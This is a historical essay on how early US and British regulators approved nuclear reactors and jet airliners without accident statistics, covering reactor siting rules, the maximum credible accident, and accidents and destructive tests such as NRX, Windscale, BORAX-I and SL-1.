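# How Early Nuclear and Aviation Regulators Handled Hazards Without an Accident Record

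## What regulators knew about reactors and jets when they began

Commercial nuclear power and jet air travel both began in the 1950s. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, started carrying passengers in 1952. Civilian power reactors followed at Calder Hall in England in 1956 and at Shippingport in Pennsylvania at the end of 1957. In each case, a public authority had to approve a dangerous machine that hardly anyone had used, and the two sets of regulators settled on different methods for doing so.

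People who write about AI rules also ask how to regulate hazards without an accident record, because developers release new systems with almost no history for estimating how often they fail. If early regulators managed tolerably well with reactors and jets despite the same gap, the missing history is a weaker objection to AI safety rules than it first looks.

One early view was that no authority could yet set safeguards for reactors. An engineer who joined the first American committee on reactor safety in 1947 told its chairman, the physicist Edward Teller, that safeguards should rest on experience, and that government reactors were too new to have provided any. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) records that he resigned after one meeting, citing the pressure of other duties. The other members continued to judge the safety of reactors.

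### Why a reactor stays dangerous after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms, and operators stop this chain reaction by pushing in rods of a material that absorbs neutrons. The fuel keeps producing heat after that because each split also leaves two fragments, called fission products, most of which are intensely radioactive. AECL (1954), the Canadian state atomic company, explained in a press release after an accident that the metal sheath around each fuel rod is meant to keep the fission products out of the cooling water.

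The fragments go on decaying for seconds, days or years, and every decay gives off a little heat. McCullough, Mills and Teller, in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper for the 1955 Geneva conference on atomic energy, gave a formula for this decay heat in a reactor that has run for a long time:

$$P(t) = 0.07\,P_0\,t^{-0.2}$$

Here P₀ is the normal power and t is the number of seconds since shutdown, from one second onwards. Because the exponent is small, the heat falls very slowly. A reactor producing 250 megawatts of heat (enough for about 60 megawatts of electricity) still produces 17.5 megawatts one second after shutdown, a little over 4 after a quarter of an hour, and 1.7 more than a day later. If the pumps fail or a pipe breaks, that is enough to melt the fuel. McCullough and his co-authors gave the example of the Materials Testing Reactor in Idaho, whose fuel would melt without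 a chain reaction if it were suddenly removed and left in the open air, though probably not if it were kept under water.

Melting is dangerous because it releases fission products. The same paper estimates that the 250-megawatt reactor makes about 100 kilograms of them a year, and that a day after shutdown they are still as radioactive as 300 tons of radium. Nobody can see or smell a lethal amount. The other well-known danger was a reactivity excursion, in which the power of a badly controlled reactor can rise a thousandfold in under a second. Such an excursion is nothing like an atomic bomb. The paper treats its force as a fairly minor concern and compares it, even in the worst designs, to that of a car crash. The danger was that it could break open the core and release the fission products.

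### What was new about jets

Jets exposed airliners to familiar dangers at speeds and altitudes that airlines had never met. A propeller airliner of about 1950, such as the Douglas DC-6, cruised at roughly 300 miles an hour and 20,000 feet. The Comet flew about 50 percent faster and at up to 40,000 feet, and the Boeing 707, which followed in 1958, was faster still. As an aircraft nears the speed of sound, shock waves form on the wing, and they can shake the structure or change how the aircraft responds to the controls.

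Jets fly high because they burn much less fuel per mile there, but the air at that height is too thin to keep anyone conscious, so the cabin has to stay pressurised. At 40,000 feet, a person who loses cabin pressure can act usefully for well under half a minute, compared with several minutes at the heights where older airliners flew. Piston airliners already had pressurised cabins, with a pressure difference of between four and six and a half pounds per square inch, but the Comet's was about 8¼. At that pressure, every square foot of skin carried an outward force of more than half a ton, which was applied and removed on each flight.

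### The bodies that had to decide

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons, and kept reactors a government monopoly. A second Act in 1954 let private companies own reactors and gave the AEC two jobs, encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety. The AEC kept both until Congress abolished it and a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, opened in January 1975, according to the commission's *Our History*. Members of Congress had considered dividing the work in 1954. According to Mazuzan and Walker, they decided against it partly because trained people were scarce and two agencies would have competed for the same few engineers. The two jobs were in tension from the start. In 1955 Willard Libby, one of the AEC's commissioners, worried that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

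The AEC relied on outside experts for technical judgment. Teller's Reactor Safeguard Committee began work in 1947, and friends of his who wanted faster progress called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. In 1953 the AEC merged it with a second group, which had studied reactor sites, to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). Its members were part-time consultants, and the workload soon became too much for them. The Reactor Safeguard Committee had met twenty times in six years, while the ACRS held seven full meetings in about a year, ending in April 1955. That month the AEC set up a full-time staff to evaluate reactor hazards. The ACRS became a statutory body in 1957.

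Aviation had older institutions. In the United States, the Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the airworthiness rules and investigated accidents, while the Commerce Department's Civil Aeronautics Administration applied the rules and issued the type certificate that approves a design. The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration, took over the rules and certificates after a 1958 Act. In Britain, the Air Registration Board, founded in 1937, wrote the requirements and checked each design against them. Aircraft makers, airlines and insurers all had seats on the board. American law required the aviation bodies to encourage air transport as well as police it, so the AEC was not alone in having a double role. But the AEC owned the reactors its advisers judged before 1954, whereas the aviation bodies did not own the airliners they certified.

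### Three meanings of "no track record"

People use the phrase for at least three different situations:

- *No accidents.* Nobody has yet seen the technology fail badly, so nobody has learned from a failure.
- *No operating hours.* The technology has run too little to yield failure rates, whether or not anything has gone wrong.
- *No experience at the size or use now proposed.* The technology has run for years, but in smaller machines or in a different kind of service.

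A technology can lack one of these and have the others, and both reactors and jets did.

By the mid-1950s, reactors had run for longer than an outsider might guess. The wartime bomb project started three plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, Washington, in 1944 and 1945. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes how the AEC took them over, built more there and at Savannah River, South Carolina, and hired General Electric to run Hanford and DuPont to run Savannah River. Thirteen of these reactors had started up by the middle of 1955. Adding the time since each start gives about fifty reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), but the true figure is lower because reactors are sometimes idle. Experimental reactors added more variety than operating time. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) lists several, including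 a small breeder reactor that made the first useful electricity in December 1951, the Materials Testing Reactor of 1952 and a submarine prototype of 1953.

Fifty reactor-years of experience is enough to learn a fair amount about how pumps and valves wear out, but it is nearly useless for estimating the rate of rare disasters. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate of a failure that hasn't occurred in n years could still be as high as 3/n a year (at 95 per cent confidence). Fifty reactor-years without a disaster are therefore compatible with a rate of one every seventeen reactor-years. An operator would need three million reactor-years without a disaster to show by experience alone that the chance is below one in a million per reactor-year.

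Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that in 1950 Teller's committee, alarmed about possible reactor runaways at Hanford, said its concerns would go away if somebody could show that the odds of a disaster were as low as one in a million. General Electric tried to calculate the odds but could not, because it lacked operating experience and computing power. In 1957 the AEC polled experts and put the chance of a catastrophic power-reactor accident in the same range, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact number.

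The Atomic Energy Commission said in its report for the second half of 1956 that reactor experience was still too limited to write formulas that would assure safety in every case. But it said that ten years of designing, building and running government reactors gave "a sound basis for judgments".

### Two reactor accidents

McCullough and his co-authors told the Geneva conference in 1955 that there had been "essentially no reactor accidents leading to serious consequences", and therefore no accident statistics to go by. They called this luck and did not expect it to last. They knew of at least one accident, since their references include an article on cleaning up a Canadian reactor after its core had partly melted. They meant that no reactor had yet hurt the public.

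The Canadian reactor was NRX, a 30-megawatt research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. It had run for about five years before its accident in December 1952, which Cross (1980), in *The Chalk River Accident in 1952*, calls the first destructive accident in a fairly large reactor of its kind. The official account is Lewis (1953), *The Accident to the NRX Reactor on December 12, 1952*. Any seven of NRX's twelve shut-off rods, fully inserted, were supposed to keep the chain reaction from starting. The first step of a start-up raised four rods and left eight in place, one more than necessary, to allow for one undetected failure.

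An operator in the basement opened the wrong valves, and several rods rose. His supervisor saw the warning lights, went down and closed the valves. He assumed the rods had dropped back, but two or three had stuck after dropping just far enough to turn off the lights that showed they were raised. The supervisor then telephoned his assistant and mistakenly told him to press buttons 4 and 1 instead of 4 and 3. Button 1 raised the first four rods. With the others stuck, only five or six remained fully in, and the power began to climb. The assistant tried to shut the reactor down about twenty seconds later, but only one of the four rods went back in, and it moved slowly.

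Lewis thought even this would have done little harm if some of the fuel had not been on reduced cooling for an experiment. The water around those rods boiled, which in this design raised the power further, and uranium and its aluminium sheathing melted. A physicist in the control room used the switch that drained the heavy water the reaction depended on, and the power fell to zero within a minute. About a million gallons of contaminated water flooded the basement. Lewis put the radioactivity in it at 20,000 curies; Touran (2024), in *The world's first nuclear meltdown*, gives 10,000. AECL rebuilt NRX, raised its power and ran it until 1993.

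Lewis saw a risk in adding protection after every failure. People joked that the NRX reactor had 900 devices for shutting it down and one for starting it up. He thought a few more safety devices might stop it from running at all, or complicate the operators' work so much that they caused a quite different accident.

The second accident did affect the public. Britain's two Windscale reactors, on the north-west coast of England, made plutonium for weapons. Each had a graphite core, and fans blew cooling air through it and out of a tall chimney. In October 1957 one of them caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. The authorities banned local milk in the worst-hit strip of coast for about six weeks, and some three million litres were poured away.

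Two years before the Windscale fire, McCullough and his co-authors described nearly the same accident. They wrote that overheated uranium in an air-cooled graphite reactor could catch fire and ignite the graphite, and that the cooling air would then carry fission products out through the exhaust. They had in mind a runaway or a loss of cooling as the trigger, whereas the Windscale fire began while operators were heating the core to release energy stored in the graphite. Still, this is a fair example of people foreseeing a failure without an accident to learn from, though their published warning did not prevent the fire.

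Secrecy limited what others could learn from the accident. The Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, told the House of Commons on 8 November that he wanted to give the fullest possible information (Hansard, 1957), and published a less technical version of the inquiry's findings. The full text, the Penney committee's *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, stayed closed until January 1988. American specialists learned more than the British public because a US team went to England and briefed the ACRS.

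### Experience of the wrong kind

By the end of 1957 reactors had built up operating hours and had accidents, but not in the kind of service that utilities now proposed. The Hanford and Windscale reactors made plutonium at remote sites, and neither kind had to raise high-pressure steam for a turbine. A power station has to do that for decades, and McCullough and his co-authors noted that there would be economic reasons to build it closer to the cities that buy the electricity. In September 1957, less than a month before the Windscale fire, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1957) reported on the pressurized-water plant that the Yankee company wanted to build at Rowe, Massachusetts. The plant was to produce 492 megawatts of heat, and the committee identified three novel features that affected its safety. Utilities would soon order plants several times as large. Relevant operating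 experience came only after the approvals. In June 1963 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) brought about 250 specialists to Vienna to discuss their experience with running power reactors. They found the record generally satisfactory and most of the trouble in conventional parts of the plants.

The gap in knowledge was smaller for jets. Air forces had flown them since 1944, and many had crashed. By the time Boeing sought approval for the 707, the US Air Force had for several years been flying very large numbers of the company's B-47, a swept-wing bomber with six jet engines. Engineers therefore knew a lot about jet engines and flight near the speed of sound. They knew less about how a large pressurised cabin would hold up to several airline flights a day for years, carrying passengers without parachutes or ejection seats. The Comet provided the first airline experience with jets,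 but only a limited amount before two broke up in the air from metal fatigue in 1954. The older of the two had flown for fewer than 4,000 hours.

Aviation regulators could also compare a new design with decades of propeller airliner accidents, each of which had been limited in size. Teller thought this limit was the decisive difference between aeroplanes and reactors. He wrote that a mistake in an aeroplane's safety devices might kill 150 people, while one with a reactor in the wrong place could endanger a whole city. Industry had always learned by trial and error, but with reactors "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic".

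## Distance, containment and the maximum credible accident

Teller's committee could not say how often a reactor would fail, so it asked how far away people should be if one did. By 1948, according to Mazuzan and Walker, it had a rule of thumb for the radius of the area that a reactor's operator had to control. Engineers usually cite it from the committee's 1950 report, WASH-3:

$$R = 0.01\sqrt{P}$$

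R is in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The committee assumed that half of the fission products escaped in a cloud, with no building to contain them, and it allowed for the weather and for the time people need to get away. Someone at the edge of the area would still receive 300 roentgens over the whole body, a dose that kills some people. The formula does not depend on how likely the accident is.

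A reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat needs a radius of one mile. One producing 3,000 megawatts (about 1,000 megawatts of electricity) needs 17.3 miles, which makes a circle of about 940 square miles, a little less than the land area of Rhode Island. The area is proportional to the power, at nearly a third of a square mile per megawatt, so building fewer, larger plants would save no land. The AEC had that much land in Washington State and Idaho, but utilities did not, and they wanted to build near their customers because power lines were expensive. In New York City, where many lines had to run underground, Consolidated Edison (Con Edison) put the cost at $3 million a mile.

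### A building in place of miles

Engineers at General Electric found a way around the formula in the early 1950s. They put a prototype submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Albany, Troy and Schenectady, inside a large steel containment, a strong and nearly leak-tight building. If a pipe broke, steam and fission products would fill the building and leak out slowly, so much of the radioactivity would decay before it could escape. The Argonne laboratory near Chicago soon had a reactor in a gas-tight concrete building, and the Shippingport reactor also had a containment, as did nearly every American power reactor after it.

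But nobody had worked out how many miles of distance a containment could replace. In 1956 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper asked whether it might be wiser to keep reactors away from people. Libby replied for the AEC that an absolutely safe reactor was no more possible than an absolutely safe oil refinery. He wrote that the AEC would accept a site near a dense population if its review showed that the containment would not release any "significant amount" of radioactive material. He still expected a "reasonable distance" between reactors and big cities but gave no figure for it.

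The AEC therefore judged each site separately, sometimes with odd results. In 1958 it reviewed a small plant at Elk River, Minnesota. The applicant calculated that a person who stayed at the site boundary for eight hours after an accident would receive a thyroid dose of 4,800 rem. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for how harmful different kinds of radiation are.) The AEC's staff and the ACRS worried that accepting this figure might set far too high a standard, but they approved the site with conditions on the containment and on buying more land. Parillo (2019), in *10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria*, quotes a 1959 AEC report which found that applicants' estimates of the worst accident and its doses varied widely. The AEC attributed this more to differences in engineering judgment than to differences between the reactors.

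### What the worst accident might do

Congress wanted damage estimates because it was considering the bill that became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which the government would pay for reactor damage beyond what private insurers would cover. Brookhaven National Laboratory made the estimates, which the AEC published in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740.

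The Brookhaven group imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about thirty miles from a major city, with a site boundary 2,000 feet away. The reactor had been running for 180 days, long enough to build up a nearly full load of fission products. Mazuzan and Walker give the results for three releases:

| What escapes from the containment | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None likely | None likely |
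| All the noble gases and iodine, 1% of the strontium | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 |
| Half of all fission products | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 |

For the largest release, estimated deaths ranged from none to 3,400, and property damage from $500,000 to about $7 billion. The ranges are wide because the group tried four kinds of weather and two particle sizes. People remember the highest figures, though the group warned that some weather could make the results even worse. The $7 billion estimate was fourteen times the bill's $500 million ceiling.

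For its 1957 study of reactor accidents, the AEC asked experts how likely a catastrophe was. Some refused to give a number. The rest put the chance of a major release outside the containment between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The AEC conceded that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact" but used them to estimate the risk to the public. Assuming a hundred reactors, the most pessimistic answer and 3,000 deaths per accident, it put the chance of a reactor killing any given person at one in fifty million a year, compared with one in 5,000 for car accidents.

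Wellock reports that the AEC tried again in 1964 and 1965 to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident, and did no better. Reactors had become larger, so an accident could do more damage. One contractor had very little data and could only conclude that major accidents would happen at most once every 500 reactor-years. Another method gave a probability between one in a hundred million and one in ten quadrillion. The regulatory staff decided that the estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the results.

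### Choosing an accident to plan for

Without a usable probability, the regulators had to choose which accident to plan for. Mazuzan and Walker explain that planning for the worst conceivable accident would have ruled out any site within hundreds of miles of a town, while giving full credit to enough safety equipment would have made any site acceptable. The regulators settled on the maximum credible accident, which they defined as the most hazardous release that a single equipment failure or operating error could cause.

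For water-cooled reactors, the maximum credible accident was defined as the complete break of a large cooling pipe. In this scenario, the water flashes to steam, the fuel melts from its own decay heat, and some of the fission products escape into the containment, which stays intact.

Regulators had no numerical threshold separating credible accidents from incredible ones. When the ACRS discussed its practice in 1958, one member observed that nobody had analysed how probable a maximum credible accident was. The regulators also knew that they might have overlooked a worse accident. A single failure is a doubtful basis for judging what is credible, because the NRX accident involved several failures.

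In the regulators' defense, they did not need to foresee every cause, as long as no credible accident released more radioactivity than the one they had chosen. The pipe-break accident they assumed was also more severe than their definition required. A broken pipe melts the fuel only if the emergency cooling also fails or falls short, so they were already assuming more than one failure.

### The 1962 site criteria

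In 1959 the AEC proposed siting distances, including at least a quarter of a mile around any reactor and ten to twenty miles between a large reactor and a large city. Utilities and manufacturers objected that the public would remember such figures, and the AEC withdrew the proposal. Clifford Beck, who led its hazards staff, then drafted criteria that limited the radiation dose and left applicants to calculate the distance.

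The ACRS resisted this as well. Its chairman, Leslie Silverman, wrote that nobody could prove the numbers from experiments or data, and the committee feared that the public would treat them as certain. Beck admitted that the numbers were partly arbitrary, but argued that published figures were better than the undefined procedure the AEC had been using, and that companies would do research to justify more favorable figures for their own reactors. The two sides compromised by calling the criteria a guide. The AEC published them in April 1962 as Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 100).

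An applicant had to work out three distances:

- *The exclusion area*, which the operator controls. A person at its edge for the first two hours of the accident must not receive more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid.
- *The low population zone* around it, with few enough residents to evacuate or otherwise protect. The same limits apply to a person who stays at its outer edge until the radioactive cloud has passed.
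- *The population centre distance*, measured to the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people. It must be at least one and a third times the radius of the low population zone.

The method was in a companion document, TID-14844, by DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962), *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*. It works as follows for Commonwealth Edison's Dresden plant in Illinois, which produced 630 megawatts of heat, and for a person half a mile downwind:

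1. After a long run, the core holds about 25,100 curies of iodine-131 per megawatt, or 15.8 million curies in all. (The curie measures radioactivity.)
2. The melting fuel releases all of its noble gases, half of its iodine and 1 percent of its solids into the building. Half of the released iodine sticks to surfaces, which leaves about 4 million curies of iodine-131 in the air.
3. The building leaks 0.1 percent of its contents a day. In two hours, one part in 12,000 gets out, or about 330 curies.
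4. The wind blows straight at the person at one metre per second, in the kind of still weather that keeps a cloud together near the ground. Someone breathing at a working rate inhales roughly one part in three million of the leak, a little over a ten-thousandth of a curie.
5. Iodine collects in the thyroid, where each curie inhaled gives 1.48 million rem. That makes about 170 rem from iodine-131, and four other forms of iodine bring the total to about 310.

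Half a mile is therefore almost exactly where the dose meets the limit. For the two-hour thyroid dose, the equations boil down to

$$D \approx 0.355\,P\left(\frac{d}{1000}\right)^{-1.5}$$

with D in rem, P in megawatts of heat and d in metres. A 3,000-megawatt plant, twice the size of the largest in the document's tables, would need an exclusion radius of about 1.4 miles by this formula. The old rule required 17.

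DiNunno and colleagues compared their method with fifteen plants that companies had proposed or the AEC had authorised. The table shows five of them, with the radius from the old rule added (all distances in miles):

| Plant | Heat (MW) | Old rule | Exclusion radius, calculated | Exclusion radius, actual | Population centre, calculated | Population centre, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden | 630 | 7.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.9 | 14 |
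| Indian Point | 585 | 7.6 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 9.4 | 17 |
| Yankee | 485 | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 21 |
| Shippingport | 270 | 5.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Elk River | 58 | 2.4 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 2.0 | 20 |

Ten of the fifteen met both distances. Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, had too small an exclusion radius, but the AEC accepted its unusual double containment as compensation.

### How much the numbers could bear

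DiNunno and colleagues wrote that they meant to produce distances "generally consistent with current siting practices", and they had chosen assumptions that roughly reproduced what the AEC was already approving. The close match at Dresden is therefore not a successful test of the method, and it gives little evidence about whether the approved sites were safe.

The thyroid limit of 300 rem had even less basis than the whole-body limit of 25 rem. The 25 rem came from a recommendation on the dose a radiation worker could receive once in a lifetime, in an emergency. The 300 rem had no such source, and Mazuzan and Walker call it "completely arbitrary". J. A. Swartout of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told the AEC that existing standards for workers implied a six-to-one ratio between thyroid and whole-body doses, which would make the thyroid limit 150 rem. The thyroid dose set the exclusion distance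 for all the larger reactors. At 150 rem, Dresden would have needed about 0.8 miles, but it had only half a mile.

DiNunno and colleagues called both figures reference values for comparing sites, not acceptable doses for the public. They offset some of the guesswork with pessimistic assumptions elsewhere. They estimated that the calculated doses could be five to ten times too high because a real leak would slow as the pressure fell, and another two to fifty times too high if the wind shifted over several days. Better weather, which most sites have about three-quarters of the time, could cut the dose by a factor of five to a thousand. They also ignored any reduction in dose from water sprays or air filters inside the building.

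All of these margins depend on the containment holding. The calculated dose at Dresden is near 300 rem only because one part in 12,000 of the airborne iodine escapes in the first two hours. If all of it escaped, the same calculation would give a dose 12,000 times as high, and no plausible change in the wind would offset that. According to the document, the consequences would increase by "many orders of magnitude" if the containment failed at the outset. By 1966 reviewers doubted that containment would survive a meltdown in the much larger plants then on order.

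Beck's staff at the AEC had added the population centre distance partly to protect large towns in an accident that breached the containment. The industry's trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, wanted it removed because the factor of one and a third had no technical basis. The AEC kept the distance, though it took whole passages of the final text from the Forum's redraft. It also dropped a sentence from the 1961 draft which said that even in an accident too unlikely to be credible, the number of deaths "should not be catastrophic". Parillo notes that several commenters had objected to the wording.

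### A reactor in Queens

The criteria allowed, and even encouraged, applicants to show that other factors mattered more than those in the guide. Con Edison tried to do this in December 1962, when it applied to build the world's largest power reactor at Ravenswood in Queens, New York City, across the East River from Manhattan. The plant would produce 1,000 megawatts of electricity, while the largest American nuclear stations at the time produced less than 300.

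According to Walker, Con Edison's site fell far short of the guide. The method in TID-14844 gave an exclusion radius of one mile and a population centre distance of 21.5 miles. The site's exclusion area measured 675 by 550 feet, and five million people lived or worked within five miles of it.

If a containment leaks nothing, the only dose outside comes from radiation passing through its walls, which thick concrete can greatly reduce. Con Edison made roughly this argument for its proposed concrete dome, which would be seven feet thick and lined with two steel shells two feet apart. Pumps would keep the gap between the shells below atmospheric pressure and return any leak to the inside. The company said that no radioactivity would escape even if the whole core melted. "Either these plants are safe to build or they're not," said its chairman, Harland Forbes, who thought the number of people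 living nearby was irrelevant.

The regulatory staff did not accept this. Its computer runs indicated that the design would exceed the dose limits even if every safety system worked as planned. In a draft report, the staff wrote that the problem of demonstrating "a guaranteed essentially zero release" appeared overwhelming. Members of the ACRS subcommittee agreed among themselves that fission products could bypass the double containment in many ways. Many Queens residents also opposed the plant, and David Lilienthal, a former chairman of the AEC, told Congress that he "would not dream of living" in the borough if it had a large reactor.

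Con Edison withdrew its application in January 1964, saying it could buy cheap hydroelectric power from Canada. One ACRS member remarked that this did not fit the company's earlier argument about the cost of power lines. Walker thinks the reviewers' doubts played a major part in the withdrawal and may have decided it. But the AEC never formally refused the application, so Ravenswood set no precedent.

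The question came up again a year later, when Boston Edison proposed a large reactor nine miles from the centre of Boston, with a million people living within ten miles. The staff now asked the commissioners to rule out large cities until newer safety systems had been in use elsewhere, which it thought would take about ten years. In answer to Forbes, it argued that officials can evacuate a few thousand people after an accident but not several million, and that a small release that would disperse harmlessly in the countryside could cause serious trouble in a city.

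The commissioners would not adopt a ban. The AEC's own reactor developers said that one would hurt the public image of reactor safety, and the ACRS also opposed it. Walker writes that in practice the AEC kept reactors out of densely populated urban sites without ever defining a cutoff. The ACRS did suggest a condition for building in cities, writing in a 1965 draft that reactors there "should closely duplicate reactors with demonstrable and favorable operating experience". Because distance could not protect the public at these sites, the committee wanted an operating record, which it had not required elsewhere.

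## Destroying reactors on purpose to learn how they fail

The siting rules were based on a hypothetical accident, but the AEC could get experimental evidence about another kind, the reactivity excursion. At the National Reactor Testing Station, several hundred square miles of desert that the AEC owned in Idaho, its contractors could let a reactor run away and measure what happened.

### Seventy runaways in one summer

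The first experiments had a commercial purpose. In 1952 Samuel Untermyer of Argonne National Laboratory pressed for a test of whether a water-cooled reactor could protect itself by boiling. *Transient and Steady State Characteristics of a Boiling Reactor* (Dietrich and Layman, 1954) attributes much of a reactor's cost to its hazards, which required large sites, special buildings and high insurance premiums. A reactor that stopped its own runaways would avoid some of that expense.

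The idea relies on the water between the fuel plates. The water slows the neutrons released when an atom splits, which makes them far more likely to split uranium-235. When the water boils, steam takes its place, more neutrons escape from the core and the chain reaction weakens. In Argonne's reactor, steam in about 15 percent of the water space would cancel an excess reactivity of 4 percent, at which each generation of neutrons is 4 percent larger than the last.

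The steam also has to form quickly enough. A little under 1 percent of neutrons appear late, some of them many seconds after the fission, because they come from decaying fragments. As long as the excess reactivity is smaller than this share, the chain reaction has to wait for the late neutrons, and operators have time to control it. Above that, the power grows without them, and it multiplies by 2.7 in a time called the period:

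$$T \approx \frac{\ell}{\rho - \beta}$$

Here ρ is the excess reactivity, β is the fraction of neutrons that are delayed (about 0.75 percent), and ℓ is the average time between neutron generations. In this reactor, ℓ is about 65 millionths of a second. An excess reactivity of 2.1 percent gives a period of about 5 milliseconds, so the power grows about sevenfold in a hundredth of a second. At 4 percent, the period is 2 milliseconds and the power grows about 150-fold in the same time.

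The reactor, BORAX-I, was a small core of uranium-aluminium plates in a tank of water, partly sunk in the ground. Springs could shoot its central control rod downward out of the core. The operators sat in a trailer half a mile away. In 1953 they set off about 70 runaways, increasing the reactivity in small steps, and steam stopped every one. In the most severe tests the period was 5 milliseconds and the power reached 2,600 megawatts, but the fuel plates never got hotter than about 340°C, below the 660°C at which aluminium melts. The tests threw water thirty feet into the air and bent the plates, which the team then straightened.

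Those tests started with water already close to boiling. A few others started with cold water, as many conventional reactors would, and the power and temperature rose noticeably higher because the plates had to heat the water further before it made steam.

### The last test of BORAX-I

By 1954 Argonne was about to replace the reactor and no longer needed to preserve it. Dietrich reports in *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients* that the team discussed a final, destructive test with the AEC and the ACRS. They agreed to use cold water and to aim for conditions that would just begin to melt the fuel.

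The team first ran milder tests in cold water, with periods from about 13 to 130 milliseconds. Steam again halted each rise in power. In the longer runs the power then settled between 1 and 10 megawatts, where the reactor made just enough steam to cancel the extra reactivity. For the last test, the team planned to eject a stronger rod, worth about 4 percent in reactivity. Extrapolating from the few cold-water tests of 1953, they expected the test to release about 80 megawatt-seconds of energy and melt about 4 percent of the fuel plates.

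On the morning of 22 July 1954, with the wind blowing towards empty desert, the experimenters ejected the control rod. The power rose with a period of 2.6 milliseconds and peaked at between 13 and 20 billion watts. The reactor released about 135 megawatt-seconds, roughly the energy in a gallon of petrol, and most of the core melted. The explosion tore apart the tank, threw the 2,200-pound control-rod mechanism 30 feet into the air and scattered pieces of fuel up to 300 feet away. A column of dark smoke rose about 80 feet. The tank was designed for 125 pounds per square inch, but a dent in a recovered pressure gauge indicated that the pressure had reached at least 6,000, and probably more than 10,000.

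The energy was about 70 percent higher than predicted, a moderate error for an extrapolation this long. But the core was already close to melting at the predicted energy, so the extra heat meant losing most of the plates rather than a few. Dietrich blamed the shortage of cold-water data. Looking back, he found that the peak power fitted the trend of the milder tests fairly well, as did the energy after a correction whose size he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. But the earlier tests had produced nothing like the pressure in this one.

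Steam stopped the chain reaction in the last test, but too late to save the fuel. A fuel plate generates heat inside and makes steam at its surface. In a runaway with a period of 15 or 20 milliseconds, the heat has time to spread, and the centre is only a few percent hotter than the surface. At 2.6 milliseconds, the centre heats up more than twice as much as the surface. One sensor kept working until the surface of its plate reached about 370°C. By then the reactor had released only a fifth of the energy it would release in the test, and Dietrich calculated that the middle of the plate must already have been melting.

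Dietrich could not tell what had caused the explosion. Molten metal might have turned water to steam almost instantly, or the aluminium might have reacted chemically with the water. A Navy explosives expert estimated that 6 to 17 pounds of TNT would have done similar damage. The nuclear energy was equivalent to about 70 pounds, enough to account for the explosion without a chemical reaction, but Dietrich could not rule one out.

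Radiation half a mile from BORAX-I exceeded 400 milliroentgens an hour for a moment and fell below 1 within five minutes. A survey found no sign that much of the radioactivity had left the area. These results offered little reassurance about power stations, because BORAX-I had run only briefly and held few of the long-lived fission products that build up in a power reactor over months.

### SL-1

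The AEC declassified Dietrich's report in August 1955. Five and a half years later, a very similar runaway killed three people at the same testing station.

SL-1 was a small Army prototype reactor for supplying heat and electricity to remote Arctic radar stations. Argonne had designed it, drawing on its experience with BORAX. On the night of 3 January 1961, three servicemen were reconnecting the control rods to their drives after a shutdown. They had to lift the central rod about four inches by hand. One of them pulled it up about twenty inches, and nobody has established why. The power rose with a period of about 4 milliseconds and peaked near 20 billion watts, and the reactor released about 130 megawatt-seconds of energy. Steam drove the water above the core against the lid so hard that the whole vessel jumped about nine feet, and all three men died.

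The SL-1 accident released almost the same energy as the BORAX-I test, and in both cases the cause was the sudden removal of the central rod. Argonne's engineers used springs to remove the rod in 1954 and stayed half a mile away, whereas someone standing on top of SL-1 could remove its rod by hand. SL-1's designers had the relevant physics but lacked, or did not apply, a rule that no single rod should be able to start the chain reaction. Reactor designers later adopted such a rule, usually called the stuck-rod criterion, which requires the other rods to keep the reactor shut down even when the most powerful rod is all the way out.

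SL-1's operating history offered some evidence of how likely such a mistake was, which a destructive test could not. Its rods had often stuck in the months before the accident, and boron strips that helped keep the reactor shut down had been deteriorating. Together, these facts were good reason to worry about someone tugging at the central rod, even without the results from BORAX-I.

### SPERT and the search for a threshold

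In 1954 the AEC had hired the Phillips Petroleum Company to run a longer programme, the Special Power Excursion Reactor Tests (SPERT). For years Phillips ran only tests that left the core usable. Miller, Sola and McCardell (1964), in *Report of the SPERT I Destructive Test Program*, explain that in reactors with aluminium fuel plates, runaways with periods longer than about 8 milliseconds did little more than warp the plates, while one with a period of 2.6 milliseconds had blown BORAX-I apart. Hardly anyone had explored the range between, which included SL-1's runaway.

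The team approached the destructive range in steps to see which kinds of damage came first. A test with a period of 5.0 milliseconds melted about half a percent of the fuel surface. The next, at 4.6 milliseconds, melted 2 or 3 percent and warped nearly 80 percent of the plates too badly for reuse. But the pressure reached only about 9 pounds per square inch, in line with the earlier tests, and no measurement suggested that an explosion was near.

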